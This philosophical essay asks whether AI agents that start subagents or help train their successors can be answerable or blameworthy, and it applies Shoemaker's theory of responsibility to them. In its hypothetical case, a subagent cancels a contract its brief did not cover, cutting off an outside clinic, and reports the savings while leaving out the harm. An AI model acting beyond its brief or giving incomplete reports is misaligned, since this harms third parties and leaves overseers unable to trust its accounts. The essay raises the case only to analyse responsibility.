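# Answerability and blameworthiness for AI agents that create other agents

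## AI agents that create other agents, and two questions about them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. For example, an agent can look up trains, compare fares and buy a ticket, rather than only answer a question about train times. Many agents can also start other agents, called *subagents*, and give them part of the work. AI models also help their developers design, train and test new models. A new model that may replace a model that helped build it is that model's *successor*. A *creator* is an AI agent that starts a subagent or helps build a successor.

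When a created agent does harm, the natural candidates for responsibility are the creator's *human principals*, the people and organisations who built the creator, deployed it or set it to work. It is less clear whether the creator itself bears any responsibility. Many philosophers doubt that an AI agent could ever be blameworthy, but responsibility may involve more than liability to blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker treats *answerability*, roughly being open to a demand to justify what one did, as a separate kind of responsibility, and an agent might conceivably be answerable without being blameworthy.

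### How an agent starts a subagent

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates in some detail how AI agents create other agents. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and its manual covers delegation in the section *Create custom subagents*.

The process begins when Claude, partway through a task, reaches work it can split off, such as a search that would fill its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once) with results it will never need again. Claude then picks a type of subagent by matching the work against short descriptions that users or Anthropic wrote beforehand.

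Next it writes the brief, a message that summarises the task. The brief matters a great deal, because the subagent normally starts fresh. It does not see the conversation between Claude and the user, or the files Claude has already read. It has the brief, the standing instructions for its type and, in most cases, some general notes about the project. Whatever else it needs, it must find out for itself. (There is one exception, a *fork*, which inherits the creator's whole conversation.)

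The subagent also needs tools and permissions. The file that defines its type can restrict it to a short list of tools, such as those that read files but can't change them. If the file has no such list, the subagent inherits nearly all the main session's tools, along with its permission settings. A subagent can therefore have wide powers that nobody chose specifically for it.

Then the creator starts the subagent. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, this step does not need the user's approval in Claude Code's ordinary manual mode, although editing a file and running most shell commands do. The subagent's own actions must still pass the permission checks, and no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. According to a mid-2026 version of the manual, subagents could start other subagents, down to five levels.

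Finally, the creator reads the subagent's report. The subagent's intermediate steps and their results stay with the subagent, which Anthropic lists as a benefit of the design because it keeps the creator's context short. However, the creator learns only what the final message contains. A subagent that has gone through forty contracts and cancelled one of them might report only the total saved.

Current agents are fairly good at this kind of exchange. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a prompt and getting a response, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

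A hierarchy can contain many agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's staff gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They told one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999, and no researcher steered the work after that. Anthropic's software had set up all 1,000 agents, so the lead was not a creator in the full sense, but it did decide how to divide the work.

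### How a model helps to build its successor

Developers make a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of numerical weights so that its outputs come closer to what they want. An existing model can take part at several points. It can write training data, such as sample conversations or worked solutions for the new model to imitate. It can write the code for a training run, start the run and repair it when it crashes. It can also score the new model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies behind the high-scoring attempts. The older model's standards then shape the newer one.

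This is a less direct way of creating an agent than starting a subagent. The creator need not write a brief or decide at any single moment what the new model will do. The creator's influence is spread over thousands of examples and scores, and mixed with the work of human researchers and other models.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research division was running about 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), and the agents were running experiments and analysing results as well as writing code. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured kinds of work fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models as raters and warned that a model may make the same mistakes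 as the model it rates. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. So a current model is at most one of several contributors to its successor, though its share has grown fast.

### The planner and the buyer

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group sets an AI agent, the planner, to cut its supply costs by 8 percent. The planner creates a subagent, the buyer, whose brief is to lower the price of every contract. The buyer may act alone on any contract worth less than $10,000. The brief includes nothing about other organisations that might depend on a contract.

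The buyer cancels one of the contracts, which is for $6,000 of gloves. The contract also supplied an outside clinic, which now has no gloves coming. The buyer reports the savings to the planner but doesn't mention the clinic. A few days later, the clinic's manager writes to ask why the clinic lost its supply.

The $10,000 limit reflects what the hospital group could lose by a mistake, but it doesn't indicate what anyone else could lose. The buyer's powers allowed it to cancel the contract, but its brief, read literally, did not cover cancellation, which is different from lowering the price.

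In a variant of the case, the planner helps train its own replacement. It writes practice purchasing tasks and scores the new model's attempts, giving high marks for savings. Months later, the replacement is running the group's purchasing and cancels the glove contract, though no one has told it to lower prices.

The manager's "why" runs together two questions:

- Why did the planner create the buyer, with that brief and those powers?
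- Must the planner answer for the cancellation?

The planner created the buyer, but it was the buyer that cancelled the contract. Suppose the planner had written an excellent brief that forbade the buyer to touch any shared contract, and the buyer had cancelled this one anyway. The planner could then defend everything it did in creating the buyer, but the manager might still think it owed the clinic something for what its subagent had done. Or suppose the planner had written the same careless brief it actually wrote, but by luck the buyer had cancelled nothing. There would be no harm to answer for, but the hospital group would still have good reason to ask about the brief.

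### Responsibility, blame and excuse

People use "responsible" in several senses, and at least three matter in the planner's case. An agent is *causally responsible* for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but that alone does not settle whether they are morally responsible for it. The planner is one cause of the cancellation, because without the planner there would have been no buyer. The manager who chose the figure of 8 percent is another.

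*Legal responsibility* means being liable under the law. A party can be liable for harm it neither caused nor was at fault for. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage an employee did at work, however careful the employer was. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents. Kolt asks, among other things, whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents and who should be liable when harm occurs. Today, the clinic's lawyers would pursue the hospital group or a software company, because the planner has no money and no standing in court.

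*Moral responsibility* requires more than a causal link. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's first approximation, a morally responsible agent has certain powers and capacities, and its behaviour arises in the right way from using them. Philosophers disagree about which capacities these are, but normal adults are generally thought to have them and very young children to lack them.

*Blame* is one way of responding to an agent that is morally responsible for something bad. Since P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), many philosophers have understood blame through emotions: the wronged person's resentment, onlookers' indignation and the wrongdoer's guilt. On this approach, to be *blameworthy* is to be a fitting target of such emotions.

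An emotion is *fitting*, in the narrow sense used here, when its target really is as the emotion represents it. Fear is fitting when its target is dangerous, whatever good or harm the fear does. Philosophers disagree about how resentment represents its target. For Peter Graham, resentment involves the thought that its target violated a moral requirement of respect. Gideon Rosen's account centres on an objectionable pattern of concern and adds the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, so resentment is harder to merit on his account than on Graham's.

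Whether blame is useful is a separate question from whether it is deserved, although the twentieth-century philosophers Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart connected the two by treating blame as a way to give people motives for behaving better. R. Jay Wallace objected that this account leaves out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at a past wrong and whoever did it. The distinction matters a good deal for software. If an angry message from the clinic's manager led the planner to write better briefs, the anger would have been useful, but it might still have been misplaced, because the planner may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

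An agent can escape blame through an *excuse* or an *exemption*, terms now in common use that come from Gary Watson. An excuse removes blame for one act. The planner would have an excuse if the contract records had listed the hospital group as the only customer, so that no reasonable search would have found the clinic. An exemption removes an agent from blame altogether because of what it is. Strawson's examples include children, whom we often view with what he called the objective attitude, as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". If AI agents are exempt, the planner's records and its care in writing the brief make no difference to whether it is blameworthy, though they could still matter a great deal to whether it made a good decision.

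### Reasons and causes

A "why" question can be a request for a cause or for a justification. Why did the planner give the buyer power to act alone below $10,000? One answer is that its training had rewarded finishing tasks quickly, and agents that delegate freely finish sooner. This answer gives a cause, which explains the grant without giving anyone grounds to think it was a good idea. Another answer is that the group has hundreds of small contracts, and asking a human about each would have taken more time than the savings justified. If the planner took this to count in favour of the grant, it is a *justifying reason*, and the manager can argue with it, for example by saying that small contracts can matter greatly to small clinics.

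The same fact can be both a cause and a reason. A deadline may have pushed the planner towards delegating, and the planner may also have seen it as a reason to delegate. In other cases there is a cause but no reason. If the buyer had inherited its powers from a default setting, as subagents in Claude Code can, the answer to "why those powers?" would be that nobody had considered the matter.

One sign that an agent acts for reasons is that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base their account of responsibility on this idea, and they say of a person under hypnosis that "his behavior would be the same, no matter what reasons there were". A rough way to check the planner is to add a note about the clinic to the records, run the task again, and see whether the brief changes.

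### What "required to give reasons" can mean

Someone who says the planner should be required to give its reasons may have any of three questions in mind, and answering yes to one does not imply answering yes to the others.

A demand for reasons makes sense only if its target acts on reasons, or at least could have done so. An engineer can explain why a thermostat switched the boiler on, but asking the thermostat to justify itself would be absurd, because it never treated anything as a reason to turn on the heat.

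Is an answer owed, and to whom? A stranger on a train can sensibly ask a passenger why she left her job, but she doesn't owe the stranger an answer. The clinic's manager has a better claim to an answer, having lost a supply of gloves. The hospital group has a different kind of claim because it gave the planner its task and powers. Either claim might be against the planner's human principals rather than the planner.

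Can the agent supply an answer? A driver who loses her memory in a crash may owe the other family an explanation she can't give, and an investigator may have to piece it together. The planner could be in a similar position, because it read only the buyer's final report and may never have known why the buyer cancelled the contract. The buyer's full transcript would help, but Claude Code deletes such transcripts after 30 days by default. A language model can also nearly always produce a plausible explanation of its reasons, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

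## Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

In David Shoemaker's theory, answerability is one of three kinds of responsibility, and an agent can be responsible in one way but not in another. He developed the theory to make sense of mixed feelings about certain people, such as those with autism, dementia or psychopathy, who seem responsible for what they do in only some respects.

### Strawson and Watson

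Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" begins from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or did it out of contempt, but the contempt will provoke far more resentment. Strawson thought that people demand some good will from one another and resent its absence. Shoemaker explains in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (2022) that it makes sense to hold someone to this demand only if they understand the emotional language in which others react when someone violates it. Strawson allowed that a person might lack the capacity for ordinary relationships in only some respects, but all his examples are of people he took to lack it altogether.

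Gary Watson pointed out that people who are exempt from resentment can still have attitudes that seem to matter morally, such as the hostility of someone with a psychosis or the indifference of a sociopath. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson distinguished two things people might mean by calling someone responsible. One, *attributability*, concerns what conduct reveals about a person's cares and ideals. Carlsson's *Shame and Attributability* retells Watson's example of a colleague who fails to return a book. Calling this shoddy criticizes the colleague without implying that they deserve to suffer for it. Conduct can also be attributable without wronging anyone else. Someone who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, safe career over a risky and more rewarding one may have acted badly, but mainly towards herself.

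Watson's other kind of responsibility, *accountability*, covers resentment, indignation and harsh treatment. Because these can hurt, philosophers usually hold that people are accountable only for what they could control. They require less control when the criticism is only that an act was shoddy or cowardly.

### From two kinds to three

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability as a third kind of responsibility. He was responding to a theory, inspired by T. M. Scanlon, that being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. He agreed that this is a real kind of responsibility, but argued that the theory confuses it with attributability and neglects accountability.

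One of Shoemaker's examples is the mother of a serial killer. As Meyer recounts in *Flavors of Responsibility* (2016), the mother sincerely believes that her son has no redeeming features and that the world will be better without him, but on the day of his execution she can't help feeling dejected. Her feeling reveals a lot about who she is, so it is attributable to her. But Shoemaker thinks it would be unreasonable to ask her to justify it, because she sees nothing in her son that merits it. Meyer doubts the assumption that his being her son is no reason to care about him. This doubt seems fair, since many parents would give that reason.

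The example of a married couple, George and Martha, illustrates Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her heavy hints. She could reasonably ask what he is thinking, but she is disappointed rather than resentful. In another version, Martha finds proof that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. For Shoemaker, George is answerable for the carnations, which fall short of Martha's hopes, and accountable for the affairs, which break a basic demand of the marriage. Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, maintains that George is answerable in both cases and that the affairs are only a more serious failure.

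In 2011 Shoemaker described accountability as being open to sanctions for flouting the demands that define a relationship. He gave up that view in *Qualities of Will* (2014), and by his 2015 book he had tied accountability to regard for others and a particular kind of anger.

### The theory in the 2015 book

Philosophers who took up Strawson's idea disagreed about what "will" meant in "good will". Some took it to be a person's character, others the person's judgement, and others the person's regard for others. Shoemaker (2015) accepts all three interpretations in *Responsibility From the Margins* and assigns each to its own kind of responsibility.

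| Kind of responsibility | What people appraise | Paired emotions | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration and disdain | Have lasting cares and commitments, and express them in attitudes and actions |
| Answerability | Judgement | Pride and regret | Weigh reasons for doing something against reasons for not doing it |
| Accountability | Regard | Gratitude and anger | Take other people seriously, by seeing their interests as reasons or by feeling with them |

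Each pair of emotions stands for a larger family. Contempt and esteem belong with disdain and admiration, for example, while resentment, indignation and guilt belong with anger. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, describes each emotion as a feeling combined with an appraisal and a tendency to act. Someone who feels admiration appraises another person as having an excellent character and is inclined to emulate them. Someone who feels regret appraises their own decision as poor and is inclined to decide differently in future. Someone who feels anger appraises a person as having slighted somebody and is inclined to confront the offender.

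Shoemaker derives the capacities from the emotions. Regret is fitting only if the decision was poor, so it can be fitting only for an agent that makes decisions of the relevant kind. He derives the capacities for the other two kinds in the same way.

Shoemaker (2017) starts from emotions, and defends this approach in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame* by comparing anger with amusement. Theorists have tried to define the funny as the incongruous, but a Dalí painting can be incongruous and merely baffling. Shoemaker thinks funny things share only the fact that they merit amusement, and he gives a parallel account of at least one kind of responsibility. People can still be angry with the wrong targets, because anger can be unmerited. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had objected to Strawson that a society that didn't hold women responsible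 would simply be mistaken about them. Shoemaker can agree, because a whole society can be wrong about which responses are merited.

The approach depends heavily on identifying the emotions correctly. In a review titled *Responsibility from the Margins*, Abelson describes Shoemaker's method as reflection on how people react to one another, combined with findings from psychology. A reader whose reactions divide up differently has less reason to accept that there are exactly three kinds of responsibility, or that Shoemaker draws the lines between them in the right places.

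In the table, people feel pride and regret about their own decisions, but admiration and anger towards others. In *Qualities of Will*, Shoemaker explains this difference by arguing that people care about how others decide mainly to improve their own decisions. But answerability also has responses to other people, such as approval and appreciation for good judgement, and disapproval, disappointment and irritation for bad judgement.

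An ordinary adult can also be responsible for an act in one of the three senses but not in another. A person who snubs a friend on a whim, for example, may show a lack of regard for the friend, and so be accountable for the snub, even though the whim reveals nothing about the person's character.

### Why answerability needs a contrast

For Shoemaker, an answerable agent must not only act for a reason but also be able to answer the question "Why did you do X instead of not-X?"

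Suppose a woman takes a job in another city while her father is seriously ill. When asked why, she says that the job pays twice as much. This is a justifying reason, but it doesn't show whether she judged well, because that depends on how the money compared with the reasons to stay. If she considered her father's illness and decided that her brother could look after him, she made a judgement that others can discuss with her. Someone might tell her that her brother is unreliable, or that she gave the money too much weight.

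Now suppose she knows her father is ill, and can repeat what the doctors said, but can't see his illness as any more a reason to stay than the colour of his curtains. Then she hasn't judged that the money outweighs his illness, because she never weighed the two. Her decision may still have bad effects, but criticising it as a poor judgement between going and staying would wrongly assume that she was able to compare the reasons for each. Talbert (2016), in a review of the book also headed *Responsibility from the Margins*, quotes Shoemaker's requirement that the agent have "access to, and judgment among, a contrast class of reasons".

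The requirement also explains why Shoemaker pairs answerability with regret. Regretting a decision means wishing one had chosen the alternative, which makes sense only for someone who could have seen something in favour of that alternative at the time.

The requirement concerns a capacity, which a person can have without using it on a given occasion. The woman is still answerable if she forgot about her father in the excitement of the offer but would see the point as soon as someone reminded her. She must be able to see his illness as a reason of some kind, but she doesn't have to agree that it was a strong one.

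A person can have this capacity in one area and lack it in another. Meyer quotes Shoemaker as saying that someone might have "various local blindnesses" and be answerable only where they can see the reasons on the other side. An agent that is very good at weighing price against quality might therefore be answerable for its choice of supplier but not for the harm that choice does to a stranger.

### Autism and intellectual disability

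Shoemaker tests the theory on groups of people who, he thinks, have some of the capacities and lack others. His verdicts depend on psychologists' findings about each group and apply to only some of its members.

In Shoemaker's account, some autistic adults are attributable and answerable but less than fully accountable. They have cares and commitments, and they can make good decisions once they have all the facts. But they find it hard to recognise some of those facts, especially ones they would have to read from other people's behaviour. Shoemaker thinks this difficulty with empathy limits their capacity for regard, so anger at them may be unfitting even when it is fitting to disapprove of a bad decision.

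This verdict is questionable even on Shoemaker's own terms. On Talbert's account of the theory, a person can show regard either by coming to feel what others feel or by coming to see their concerns as reasons. Someone who doesn't notice that a friend is upset, but takes it as a reason to apologise as soon as they learn of it, seems to show regard in the second way. So it is safer to call such a person less than fully accountable than to say, as Shoemaker does in his 2018 summary, that anger and gratitude toward them are unfitting.

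Shoemaker later worried that exemptions can harm the people they are meant to protect. In *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, he argues that withholding these emotions from people with psychological disorders, including autistic people in some social settings, can cut them off from affection and deny them recognition as equals. This is a reason to be careful about exempting people, but it doesn't show that they have the capacity in question.

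Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities have the opposite profile. Shoemaker argues that they can have characters and feel for others, but have trouble weighing reasons. If such a person hurts someone, it may not be fully fitting to criticise her for poor moral judgement. It may still be entirely fitting to be angry and to demand that she "feel what she has done" (a phrase Talbert quotes from the book), because she can do so without any complicated weighing of reasons. An agent can therefore be accountable without being fully answerable, which means that accountability is not simply answerability with harsher consequences.

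### The psychopath

Psychopaths are the hardest case, partly because Shoemaker changed his mind about them. Meyer sets passages from the article and the book side by side.

In 2011 Shoemaker thought that psychopaths were answerable, because some of what they do comes from their evaluative commitments and so it makes sense to ask them to justify it. He thought they were not accountable, because they do not grasp the demand to be sensitive to other people's interests.

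By 2015 Shoemaker had adopted the contrast requirement, which psychopaths have more trouble meeting. A psychopath may know that an act will cause pain. Shoemaker compares this knowledge to that of a spy in someone's head, who observes the person's reactions without sharing their concerns. The victim's wish to avoid pain tends not to strike the psychopath as a reason against the act. So if someone asks why he hurt the victim instead of leaving her alone, he can't see the reasons against hurting her. He can still weigh one option against another in many matters that don't involve regard for others.

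Writers on the book summarise this position differently. Abelson says that psychopaths are "answerable to some degree". Talbert emphasises that, to the degree that they can't see other people's concerns as reasons, they are not open to the disapproval that goes with answerability. Meyer finds Shoemaker conflicted. In his own 2018 summary, Shoemaker lists psychopaths among those who are answerable but not accountable, though he adds that they are capable of "certain evaluative judgments", which leaves room for a limit on their answerability.

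The best reading is probably that psychopaths are answerable in some areas but not, or only barely, where other people's interests are at stake. A psychopath who sells his car too cheaply may be able to see why he should have waited for a better offer, but he can't give the same kind of answer about cruelty. Even the car example is uncertain, because Shoemaker also suggests that psychopaths have trouble seeing their own longer-term interests as reasons.

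On this reading, psychopaths are a poor example of agents who are answerable but not accountable, because they are not answerable in the cases where a victim would most want an answer. Autistic adults are a much better example if, as Shoemaker believes, they can weigh other people's interests once they know about them.

Shoemaker also found it hard to judge whether psychopaths are responsible in the attributability sense, because if they care deeply about very little, they may not have much of a character for their actions to express. He still concluded that they are fully responsible in this sense, and that disdain for their cruelty is fitting.

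### Talbert's objection about anger

Shoemaker exempts psychopaths from accountability because he thinks the purpose of a certain kind of anger is to make the offender acknowledge what they did from the victim's point of view. A psychopath can notice that the victim is angry, and may even enjoy it, but can't give that acknowledgement. Shoemaker concludes that this kind of anger toward psychopaths is unfitting.

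Talbert replies that some fitting anger doesn't aim at being understood. People can be angry simply because another intelligent being has treated them with unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not that being could take part in a moral conversation. Since this anger responds to a moral failing, Talbert thinks it should count as blame.

Talbert also points to the committed Mafioso and the slave-owner. They are very unlikely to be moved by a victim's anger, but the anger doesn't seem out of place. Shoemaker could answer that such people have a dormant capacity for empathy, which the psychopath lacks. Talbert replies that the victim often expects no acknowledgement, so it is doubtful that seeking one is essential to the anger. People also stay angry with the dead, who can't acknowledge anything.

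The example of the dead is weaker than it first appears, because Shoemaker could say that anger at a dead man is fitting if he was capable of understanding it when he did the wrong. An emotion can also have an aim without a realistic prospect of achieving it. The psychopath is still the real test, and Shoemaker and Talbert seem to react differently to that case. Talbert's account is more natural for someone who thinks a victim's anger at a psychopath can be entirely accurate about what he did to her.

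The objection could affect answerability too. Talbert (2018) argues in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* that Shoemaker has weaker grounds than he supposes for the capacities he requires for each kind of responsibility. If an agent can merit anger without understanding it, perhaps it can merit disapproval without being able to see the reasons against what it did. Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility would then be harder to tell apart.

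### Does disapproval count as blame?

If an agent is answerable but not accountable, disapproval, disappointment or irritation may still be fitting when it judges badly. Whether the agent can be blameworthy therefore depends on whether any of these responses is a form of blame.

If blame means resentment, indignation and guilt, a person can be answerable for a decision without being blameworthy for it. A chess coach can strongly disapprove of a move without resenting the player, and the player can regret the move without feeling guilty. In this narrow sense of blame, the autistic adults in Shoemaker's account would be answerable for some bad decisions but not blameworthy for them.

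Other philosophers use "blame" more broadly. Watson held that calling the colleague's conduct shoddy is already blaming the colleague. In a 2011 passage that Smith quotes, Shoemaker also described Martha's disappointment about the carnations as "blame", though private and without resentment. If that is blame, then any answerable agent that judges badly enough can be blamed, and "answerable but not blameworthy" can describe only an agent that judged well or had an excuse.

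The choice matters beyond wording because people who disapprove want something different from people who are angry. Someone who disapproves thinks a decision was poor, and the natural reply is to defend it or decide differently next time. An angry person wants the offender to take in what they did to someone.

### Putting the questions to the planner

One question about attributability would be whether the buyer's brief and powers expressed anything lasting in the planner. The planner might hand out wide powers in every task, or it might have done so once because of how someone worded the hospital group's instructions. There would be more evidence in the variant where the planner trains its replacement, because it scores many attempts, and a steady preference for savings over everything else would show up in the scores.

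To assess answerability, the manager has to ask why the planner chose one option over another. Why did it let the buyer act alone instead of making the buyer ask first? Why did the brief cover price but not anyone else who might depend on a contract? The planner could be answerable even though it didn't know about the clinic. That depends on whether it could have treated possible harm to an outsider as a reason against granting those powers, or would have treated it as one more fact in the records, with no bearing on what to do.

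Accountability raises the question of what the angry manager could be demanding. She wants whoever did this to appreciate what it is like to run a clinic that has no gloves coming. The planner could certainly write her a message saying that it does, but the message wouldn't show that it could take up her point of view in the sense that Shoemaker's theory requires.

These questions are all about how the planner created and equipped the buyer. But it was the buyer that decided to cancel. If agents are answerable only for their own judgements, it is not obvious which of the planner's judgements the manager is asking about when she asks the planner to answer for the cancellation itself.

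## Whether an agent can be answerable and never blameworthy

Suppose the planner had written a careful brief for the buyer. The clinic's manager could ask for its reasons and find them good, in which case the planner would be answerable for the brief but not blameworthy. This can happen on a single occasion, because a person can owe an explanation and have an excellent one. It is much less clear whether an agent could be answerable for its decisions if nothing it did, however bad, could make it blameworthy. There are two arguments that no agent of any kind could be like this.

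Both arguments depend on what counts as blame. In *Why Blame?*, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes several things that people often call blame. Someone can judge that a person is blameworthy. They can take a blaming attitude, which may involve little feeling, as when a woman loses respect for a colleague. They can feel a hostile emotion such as resentment or scorn. They can also *reproach* the person, which means conveying the blame to them. People can hold back from reproach, as Gardner says he often tries to do with cold callers. He thinks only reproach should be judged by what it achieves, because it is an action.

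### Smith's argument from moral criticism

Angela Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her view supports this argument:

1. An answerable agent is open to moral criticism if it breaks a moral norm without justification.
2. Such criticism is a form of blame.
3. So an answerable agent would be blameworthy if it broke a moral norm without justification.
4. So an agent that could never be blameworthy is not answerable.

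Smith defends the theory that Shoemaker criticised in 2011. In her version, a person who can sensibly be asked to justify something is open to criticism if it violates a moral norm. This holds even if the person didn't think about their reasons at the time or doesn't remember them now, and even if nobody is in a position to demand them.

Smith counts the criticism as blame because she thinks all moral responses lie on one continuum, which includes appraisals of character, disappointment, resentment, indignation and open censure. They all require only that the person be answerable. How severe a response should be depends on how serious the failure was, on the critic's relationship with the person and perhaps on the critic's own moral record. But Smith thinks these considerations affect how people should blame someone, not whether that person is responsible. If she is right, an agent that merits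 mild moral criticism for a small wrong already has everything it would need to merit resentment for a large one.

Smith's main evidence is Shoemaker's example of a married couple, George and Martha. Shoemaker says George is answerable for the carnations he gives Martha every year and accountable for his affairs. In Smith's version of the carnation story, Martha loses patience. She either starts giving George a tiepin every year to see how he reacts or bursts out, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. George is the same man doing the same thing in both versions, so Smith can't see how he could be merely answerable in Shoemaker's and accountable in hers.

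Smith also denies that attributability is a separate kind of responsibility. Shoemaker had described a man who fears spiders while sincerely believing that they are harmless. He thought the man was responsible for his irrationality but not answerable for it, since the man has no reasons for holding two attitudes that conflict. Smith replies that the man is answerable for his irrationality because he is answerable for both the fear and the belief. In the same way, a racist is responsible for her racism because she is responsible for her contempt and for refusing to hire people. Smith suggests that the love of the serial killer's mother is based on a shared history, which a woman who had given the boy up for adoption at birth wouldn't have. Smith admits that neither she nor Shoemaker can prove their reading of such cases.

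Smith has a stronger argument from obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder explains much of what a person does, and others take account of it in dealing with them, but few people think anyone is responsible for having it. People also withdraw criticism when they learn of it. Joe may seem a coward or a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital, until they learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. This is fairly good evidence that people use words like "coward" only for those they regard as answerable. It is less clear that Smith's own theory handles the case, because, as she acknowledges, the attitudes of someone with the disorder also seem to reflect judgements.

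*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) defends Smith against Shoemaker's related argument that it is pointless to demand reasons from someone who has none to give. Hubbs draws on G. E. M. Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when the answer is that there was no reason. So if the planner gave the buyer wide powers without any thought, the manager could still be right to ask why, and "no reason" could be a damning answer.

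### Shoemaker's possible replies

Even if agents are responsible only for what they are answerable for, an agent might still be answerable without being accountable. Smith argues against that possibility using the example of George, an ordinary adult with all the relevant capacities. Changing Martha's mood in that example doesn't test Shoemaker's claim, which is that some agents have one capacity and lack another. To refute him, Smith would need to show that resentment is just as fitting towards an agent that can weigh reasons but can't take up anyone else's point of view.

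Shoemaker can also concede that George is accountable for the carnations, which would lose him the example but not the distinction. On his later theory, accountability depends on whether anger would be fitting, even if Martha doesn't feel any. Ignoring her hints year after year may well show a lack of regard for her in addition to poor judgement. If so, George was accountable even in the version where she was only disappointed.

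Smith concedes that the conditions for responsibility would be much stricter if being responsible meant being a legitimate target of eternal damnation. So she accepts that some responses could require more of their target than others, which helps Shoemaker. He believes that anger is one of these responses, because an angry person seeks an acknowledgement that only someone capable of empathy can give. Talbert disagrees, as he thinks some fitting anger doesn't depend on being understood. The dispute about whether there is one kind of responsibility therefore depends heavily on what anger is.

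Another possible reply is that asking for reasons is different from blaming. Smith claims that blame always includes a demand for justification, but it doesn't follow that every such demand is blame, and Hubbs, who sides with Smith, says that some aren't. People also ask each other for reasons out of curiosity, or because they have a similar decision to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase "holding responsible" typically comes up where someone is being blamed, which may be why answerability and blame seem harder to separate than they are. But this reply doesn't defeat the argument, which is about the criticism that follows a bad answer. If the planner said it had noticed the clinic and thought its patients didn't matter, the manager would almost certainly criticize it, even if she had asked only out of curiosity.

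Smith's argument applies only to agents that are answerable about moral matters, such as leaving a clinic without gloves. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith says that being answerable makes an agent eligible for non-moral responses, including aesthetic and epistemic ones, as well as moral ones. An agent with no grasp of moral reasons might be answerable for a careless estimate or a clumsy proof, and could merit criticism for it without ever being morally blameworthy.

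With that restriction, the argument is convincing if "blame" covers any adverse moral judgement of an agent for what it did. It is much less convincing if "blame" means resentment, indignation and guilt, because it then depends on the claim that answerability is enough to merit them. The example of George and Martha doesn't establish that claim.

### Whether an obligation to answer requires blame

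A different argument concerns whether an agent can owe an answer. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, if not by law then by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) develops a similar connection between obligation and blame. For Darwall, as Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, puts it, equal members of the moral community have mutual authority to make demands on one another. Moral obligations are what they can demand with that authority, and blame is how they hold one another to it. The argument then runs as follows:

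1. To be morally obliged to do something is to be blameworthy for failing to do it without an excuse.
2. So an agent that was obliged to answer would be blameworthy for refusing without an excuse.
3. So an agent that could never be blameworthy is never obliged to answer.

This argument has some appeal, because someone who says "you must tell me, but there would be nothing wrong with you if you refused" seems to have taken back the "must". Mason's *Blame* makes the related suggestion that accountability arguably requires people to remain open to blame. But the argument doesn't settle whether asking makes sense. The stranger on the train can still sensibly ask the passenger why she left her job.

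Many requirements don't depend on blame. A chess player must move before the clock runs out, and one who doesn't loses the game even if nobody thinks the worse of him. The hospital group could similarly make answering part of the planner's role by requiring it to give its reasons whenever an outside organisation queries a contract. If the planner didn't comply, the group could take away its power to buy things, even if the group didn't think it deserved resentment.

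Darwall could reply that this is not a moral obligation. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner 2008) discusses a comparison from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that helps explain the difference. A dog or a baby can kill someone but can't commit murder, because what they do doesn't count as violating the norm against it. Similarly, the planner's silence might breach the hospital group's rules without breaching any moral duty to the clinic. This reply seems right about the planner, because a rule that the group made for its own purposes doesn't by itself give the manager a moral claim against the planner. But she may well have a claim against the group if it could have set the planner up to give her an answer and chose not to.

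Other philosophers explain moral obligation without mentioning blame. For Joseph Raz, a duty is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. Someone who has promised to explain a decision should do so, and shouldn't weigh how tedious explaining it would be. For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On either account, whether someone who fails in an obligation is blameworthy is a separate question.

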